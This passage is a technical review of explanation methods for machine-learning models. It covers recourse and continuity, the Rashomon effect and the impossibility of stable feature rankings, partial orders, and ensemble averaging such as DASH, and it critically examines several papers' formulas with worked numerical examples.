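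The test extends to many features if each user can change only one of them, with a "left" and a "right" set for each feature. This restriction can create a conflict even where there is none for unrestricted users, as on the disc with a reach of 0.5. The applicant at $(0.6,0)$ then has to raise the first feature and the applicant at $(0,0.6)$ the second. Everyone on the quarter circle between them can leave the disc by raising the larger feature, but a continuous attribution with only one non-zero entry cannot switch from the first feature to the second without becoming zero. For users who can change several features freely, Fokkema and colleagues leave an exact test to future work, since an attribution can then point in infinitely many directions.

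### Reporting several options

Fokkema and colleagues suggest the most promising solution, which is to report a set of directions that work instead of a single vector. Mathematicians similarly describe a convex function at a kink by the set of all its tangents. At the bottom of the parabola, the explanation would be "go left or right", and it would stay the same for neighbouring points on both sides.

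However, a set can jump too. On the parabola, a user at 0.75 can move left to $-1.25$ or right to any input from 1.25 to 2.75. Just above 0.75, the left option disappears, and the set jumps because that option was 2.5 away from the nearest other one. Reporting sets has moved the jump from 0, where both options are good, to 0.75, where one disappears. That is an improvement because the jump now reflects a change in what the user can do.

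Leofante and Potyka apply the idea to counterfactuals. They first require that, for any two close inputs, the distance between their sets of counterfactuals be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. No method can guarantee this, because an arbitrarily small change to the input can remove a counterfactual at the edge of the set. They then weaken the requirement, so that the nearest counterfactual for one input must also appear in the set for every input within a certain distance.

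A method can meet this requirement by listing every counterfactual that is at most $\epsilon$ further away than the nearest one. If two inputs are less than $\epsilon/2$ apart, each one's list then includes the other's nearest counterfactual. This follows from the same triangle inequality as before, which shows that using the nearest counterfactual of a neighbour at distance $h$ adds at most $2h$ to the distance. On the disc with $\epsilon=0.1$, the list for $(0.01,0)$ covers accepted inputs up to 1.09 away, which includes $(-1,0)$, the nearest counterfactual for $(-0.01,0)$.

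That list is infinite, so Leofante and Potyka use an algorithm that builds a short list and leaves out options too similar to those already on it. In their experiments, the algorithm was more robust than DiCE, a leading method for generating varied counterfactuals. The guarantee holds only for the full list, so the evidence for the short one is experimental. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) takes a related approach and looks for whole regions of counterfactuals instead of single points.

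A method could also pick one option at random. On the parabola, the probability of advising "right" could rise steadily from 0 at $-0.75$ to 1 at $0.75$. Every piece of advice would then work, and the probabilities would change continuously, but two similar users could still get opposite advice.

Another suggestion is to explain the decision in terms of more abstract features. The disc model with $\|x\|^2-1$ in place of $\|x\|-1$ accepts the same applicants and is linear in $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. An attribution that includes these squares as extra features can indicate that the applicant at the centre should increase both. This advice is continuous and correct, but it amounts to a set of options, because the applicant can increase $x_1^2$ by either raising or lowering $x_1$ and must still choose which.

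### Which robustness, and which methods

Much of the work on "robust recourse" addresses a different problem, since the term usually means advice that stays valid after the lender updates the model, as *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes. *ElliCE* (2026), for example, computes counterfactuals that work for every model in an approximation to the set of equally accurate ones. Its optimisation problem is convex, and it guarantees that the counterfactuals are valid, unique and stable. In general, advice of this kind can still differ sharply between two similar applicants, because validity under a new model does not limit how advice changes with the input. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* also finds that such advice tends to push everyone towards majority behaviour and can widen existing disparities.

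Bilodeau and colleagues treat recourse as one of several questions a user can test. Their theorem applies only to complete and linear methods, so it leaves out counterfactuals, the usual tool for recourse. The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues includes counterfactuals, but Bilodeau and colleagues reach much broader conclusions about the methods they cover. Their result holds at a single input and does not require continuity. The conflict between recourse and continuity arises only across a range of inputs, where the direction of change that gives recourse has to switch.

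Querying the model can recover what a complete and linear attribution misses, but it cannot resolve the conflict here. Even when the parabola is fully known, both directions work at 0, and a method that may report only one of them has to switch somewhere.

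## Rankings that must hold across retrained models

When a lender retrains its model, an applicant whose file has not changed may get a different main reason for the same decision. Retraining stability would prevent this, but it is hard to achieve when two features carry nearly the same information.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the target is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise. The model $2x_1$ differs from the sum by $x_2-x_1$, which has a mean square of 0.02, while the sum has a variance of 3.98. The model $2x_2$ is equally accurate. At $(1,1)$ both models return 2, but the interventional Shapley values are $(2,0)$ for the first and $(0,2)$ for the second. The bound by Lin and colleagues on changes between models allows this because the two models differ widely at inputs such as $(1,-1)$, which almost never occur.

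### The Rashomon property and the theorem

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Caraker and colleagues, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn it into a condition on attributions. Let $s_j(f)$ be the size of feature $j$'s attribution under model $f$, averaged over the data. A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a group of correlated features, it contains models $f$ and $f'$ with

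$$s_j(f)>s_k(f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_k(f')>s_j(f').$$

The two models are meant to be equally good, although the formal definition leaves this out. The theorem states that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful to every model, so it never places a feature above another that has a higher score under that model.
- It is stable, so it is the same for every model.
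- It is complete, so for every pair it places one feature above the other.

"Complete" has nothing to do here with attributions that sum to the output. "Decisive" is a less confusing word for it.

To prove the theorem, take two features $j$ and $k$ from the same group. A decisive ranking places one of them first, say $j$. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including $f'$. But $f'$ gives $k$ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to $f'$. If the ranking places $k$ first, it is not faithful to $f$, by the same argument.

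The printed definition of faithfulness is stronger, since it requires the ranking to place $j$ above $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher score. Under that definition, the contradiction doesn't depend on decisiveness, because $f$ alone forces $j$ above $k$ and $f'$ forces the reverse. Giving up decisiveness avoids the contradiction only under the weaker definition above, which lets a ranking leave a pair unordered.

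With either definition, the theorem follows almost immediately from its premise, because a fixed ranking cannot agree with two models that contradict each other. Caraker and colleagues make this point when they compare it with Arrow's theorem on voting. Arrow's result holds even though the collective ranking may depend on every voter's preferences, while a stable feature ranking cannot depend on the model at all. The substantive part is showing that good models do contradict each other.

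### When good models disagree

Two features are exactly interchangeable if swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the features and the target unchanged. If a model ranks one such feature above the other, swapping its two inputs gives a model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. The Rashomon property therefore holds for any class of models that allows such swaps, which includes neural networks and decision trees.

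This argument does not require the features to be correlated. Caraker and colleagues list uncorrelated features as a way to avoid the theorem, but if the target is $x_1+x_2$ and the features are independent, the models $1.01x_1+0.99x_2$ and $0.99x_1+1.01x_2$ are equally good and rank the features in opposite orders.

When two features are not quite interchangeable, their correlation affects how much error a model adds by reversing their ranking. Let the true weights be 1.2 and 0.8. Moving an amount $t$ of weight from one feature to the other adds $2t^2(1-\rho)$ to the mean squared error, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Reversing the ranking takes a $t$ of just over 0.2, which adds 0.08 for independent features, or about 4 per cent of the variance to be explained. At a correlation of 0.99 it adds 0.0008, or 0.02 per cent, and few developers would reject a model for that.

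If the training algorithm is random and treats two interchangeable features alike, it is equally likely to rank either one above the other. Caraker and colleagues also give what they describe as an informal argument that exact ties have probability zero. Their own model of boosted trees contradicts this, because two features in a group of five tie three-fifths of the time. The Rashomon property still holds in that model, because each feature ranks above the other a fifth of the time.

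XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, is deterministic if it uses all rows and columns for every tree, so every random seed gives the same ranking. Changes in the data can still reverse the order of features. When Caraker and colleagues varied only which 80 per cent of the rows each model was trained on, 45 pairs of features were unstable.

### How often a fixed ranking can be right

If features $j$ and $k$ are interchangeable, a trained model is as likely to score $j$ above $k$ as the reverse. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so each is at most $1/2$. A stable ranking that places $j$ above $k$ therefore agrees with at most half of the models on that pair.

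If one feature is more important on average, a fixed ranking can do better. Suppose the difference between the two features' scores is normally distributed across training runs, with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then a share $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$ of the models reverses the average order, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This share is 16 per cent when $\Delta=\sigma$ and 2 per cent when $\Delta=2\sigma$. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula was accurate for $\Delta/\sigma$ above 0.5. Below that, it predicted reversals in 40 per cent of models on average, but the actual average was 18 per cent.

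Another of the paper's formulas wrongly gives $-1/(m-1)$ as the average rank correlation between a fixed ranking of $m$ interchangeable features and a model's own ranking. The correct average is 0 for any $m \ge 2$. With two features, for example, the correlation is 1 half of the time and $-1$ the other half.

### How far one feature leads

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much larger the leading feature's score is than that of another feature in its group.

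| Model type | Ratio of the two scores | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | scores are proportional to how often trees split on a feature, and the first feature chosen leaves the others only the signal they do not share with it |
| Lasso | infinite | the model keeps exactly one feature from each group |
| Random forest with $T$ trees | 1 plus a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ | the trees are independent and use the features equally often on average |
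| Neural network | no formula | one feature comes to dominate its group during training |

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. In a group of correlated features, one that happens to be chosen early removes most of the signal it shares with the others, so they have less to contribute later. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this concentrates SHAP values on an arbitrary member of the group.

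The formula for boosting greatly overstates how many more splits the leading feature gets than the others. At a correlation of 0.9 it gives a ratio of 5.3, but in simulations the ratio was only about 2 with trees of depth one or six, and 1.3 with trees of depth three. A single split on a normally distributed feature captures only $2/\pi$, or about 64 per cent, of its variance. Allowing for this changes the ratio to $1/(1-0.64\rho^2)$, which fits trees of depth one much better. The corrected ratio never exceeds 2.8, whereas the original grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

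The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. It often drops all but one of several highly correlated features, but the paper wrongly assumes that it does so at every positive correlation. Suppose two features each have a true weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.15 times the sum of the absolute weights. With unlimited data, it gives both features a weight of 0.9, so the ratio is 1.

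A ranking can be unstable even when the ratio of two features' scores is close to 1. In a large random forest, two interchangeable features have nearly equal scores, but chance decides which ranks higher, and each order comes up equally often across retrained models. A user who sees only the ranking will not know that the scores are close.

### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a standard breast-cancer dataset. Two measurements of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in the importance ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2 per cent. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each was clearly more important.

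Of the 435 feature pairs in the breast-cancer data, 37 per cent changed order more than a tenth of the time across retrained models. Part of this instability came from using different training and test data for each model. With both fixed, the share of unstable pairs was 23 per cent. For neural networks, it was 87 per cent. Random sampling in KernelSHAP explains little of the neural-network result, since repeating the calculation on a single network made only 11 per cent of pairs unstable.

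In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43 per cent of the rejected applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 models.

The broadest evidence comes from Caraker and colleagues, who trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one pair of features, with an absolute correlation above 0.5, that more than 10 per cent of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest.

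A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, however unimportant the two features are. Large datasets also have many more pairs that could qualify. Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But the test also produces false positives. By their calculation, a pair that reverses in 5 per cent of models has a 7.5 per cent chance of being counted as unstable. With 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one qualifies would be about 90 per cent if the pairs were independent. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common in benchmark data, but not that the top-ranked features are unstable in two-thirds of datasets.

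### What the Lean proofs cover

The paper comes with 305 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Other results use up to 16 axioms, including the formulas for how often boosted trees split on each feature. The Lean proof therefore shows that the ratio $1/(1-\rho^2)$ follows from those formulas, but real boosted trees depart from them in the simulations.

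Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed errors. One original axiom implied that each feature leads equally often in every list of models, which is false for a list that repeats a single model. Caraker and colleagues replaced it with an explicit condition and built a small example that satisfies all the axioms about models and attributions at once.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

One way out is to report only what all good models agree on. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, take the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss on the data is at most $\epsilon$. They drop any feature whose attribution is positive in some of these models and negative in others. Of the remaining features, they rank $i$ below $j$ only if

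$$|\phi_i(h,x)|\le|\phi_j(h,x)|\quad\text{for every model } h \text{ in the set.}$$

The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. It is stable, and no model in the set contradicts it.

For linear models, the set is an ellipsoid, and a short formula gives the range of any difference between two attributions. In the example with true weights 1.2 and 0.8, the order at $(1,1)$ holds as long as the tolerated extra error is at most $0.08(1-\rho)$. The more correlated the features are, the smaller the tolerance at which the method stops ranking them.

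Requiring agreement across models reduces the number of statements that can be made about features. Laberge and colleagues tested this on census data with random forests, allowing an error rate of up to 17 per cent, about 3 points above the best. They kept 54 per cent of the statements about signs and relative importance that they could have made if they had known the best model. The choice of $\epsilon$ determines how many statements remain, and they know of no clear rule for setting it. Their method covers additive models, kernel regression and random forests, but they doubt that anyone can realistically estimate the Rashomon set of a neural network.

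If one model among a thousand orders a pair of features differently from the rest, the pair stays unranked. Requiring only a majority of models to agree can produce cycles. If three models rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A.

A feature left out of the partial order may also still affect the model in use. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and compared a young Black defendant with an older white one. In the best-fitting model, race raised the younger man's score. Allowing 2 per cent more loss admitted models in which race lowered it, so the partial order omits race, while age remains the most important feature. This supports the conclusion that the scores can be explained without relying on race, but if a court used the best-fitting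 model, race would still raise the younger man's score.

### Averaging over an ensemble

Another way out is to train several models and average their attributions. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which averages the absolute SHAP values of $M$ independently trained models. Averaging divides the variance of each score by $M$. If two features differ by $\Delta$ on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averages reverse the order with probability of about $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. Keeping this below 5 per cent requires

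$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Three models are enough when $\Delta=\sigma$, but the two measurements of nucleus size, with $\Delta/\sigma$ of about 0.15, would need 120.

However many models are used, the difference between the averages of two exactly interchangeable features is as likely to be positive as negative, so ranking them by their averages gives a random order. The proof that DASH gives such features a tie assumes a balanced ensemble, in which each feature leads equally often. With two features and the recommended 25 models, this is impossible because 25 is odd. With 50 models, it happens by chance only 11 per cent of the time. In practice, the user has to declare a tie whenever the difference is not statistically significant, so the ranking is no longer decisive.

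Laberge and colleagues trained five small networks on data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles, and explained an input where the two features have the same value. Four networks ranked $x_2$ first, and so did the averaged attributions, which were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five. Their partial order keeps only the relations that all five networks share, so it leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other but places both above $x_3$. They prove that, under mild conditions, every relation in the partial order also holds in the averaged ranking, so averaging adds relations without contradicting the consensus.

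DASH produced a real but limited gain in experiments. In simulations with correlated features, averaging 25 models lowered the rate of reversals from 16–19 per cent to about 4 per cent. For the two measurements of nucleus size, the rate fell from 45 per cent with one model to 30 per cent with 25. The reported rate of zero with 50 models is uninformative because only 50 models existed, so any two ensembles of 50 different models would be identical.

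*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* presents evidence that training the models independently is enough to remove most of the bias in linear problems with high correlation. Its version of DASH also forces the models to use different features and accepts attributions from other methods, such as LIME and IG.

### What an average is faithful to

If the attribution method is linear, a lender that deploys the average of its models can explain that average faithfully by averaging the models' signed attributions. The averaged model may also have lower error than the individual models. In the example with five networks, its typical error was 0.42, while the individual networks had errors between 0.47 and 0.62.

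This does not carry over to DASH, because DASH averages absolute values. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in the data, and two training runs produce $2x_1-x_2$ and $2x_2-x_1$. The averaged model is $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and with baseline $(0,0)$ its Shapley value at $(1,1)$ is $(0.5,0.5)$. Averaging the absolute values gives $(1.5,1.5)$. These numbers describe how strongly a typical model from this training process relies on each feature, but they don't describe the averaged model, whose output at $(1,1)$ is only 1.

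DASH's attributions do not necessarily describe the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues stress that DASH leaves that model unchanged, and they recommend it for the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants. If the deployed model is $2x_1$, a notice that names both features as joint reasons includes one that had no effect on the decision. The attributions would also mislead an auditor checking whether this model uses a forbidden feature.

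Conditional Shapley values offer a partial remedy. For the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, with a correlation of 0.99 between the features, the values at $(1,1)$ are $(1.01,0.99)$ and $(0.99,1.01)$. The ranking still reverses, but each value changes by only 0.02. Conditional Shapley values also give credit to the feature that each model does not use.

### Explaining one model

The remaining option is to explain only the deployed model and accept that the ranking may change at the next retraining. This suits a lender who has to justify a decision already made, or an engineer looking for a fault. The lender can still train a few more models to see which pairs of features change order, and report those pairs with the explanation.

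The instability matters more to an applicant who plans to reapply. If the model is $2x_1$, a faithful explanation leads the applicant to raise only $x_1$, which will not improve the score if the retrained model is $2x_2$. A notice that names both features describes the first decision less accurately, but an applicant who raises both will score higher under either model.
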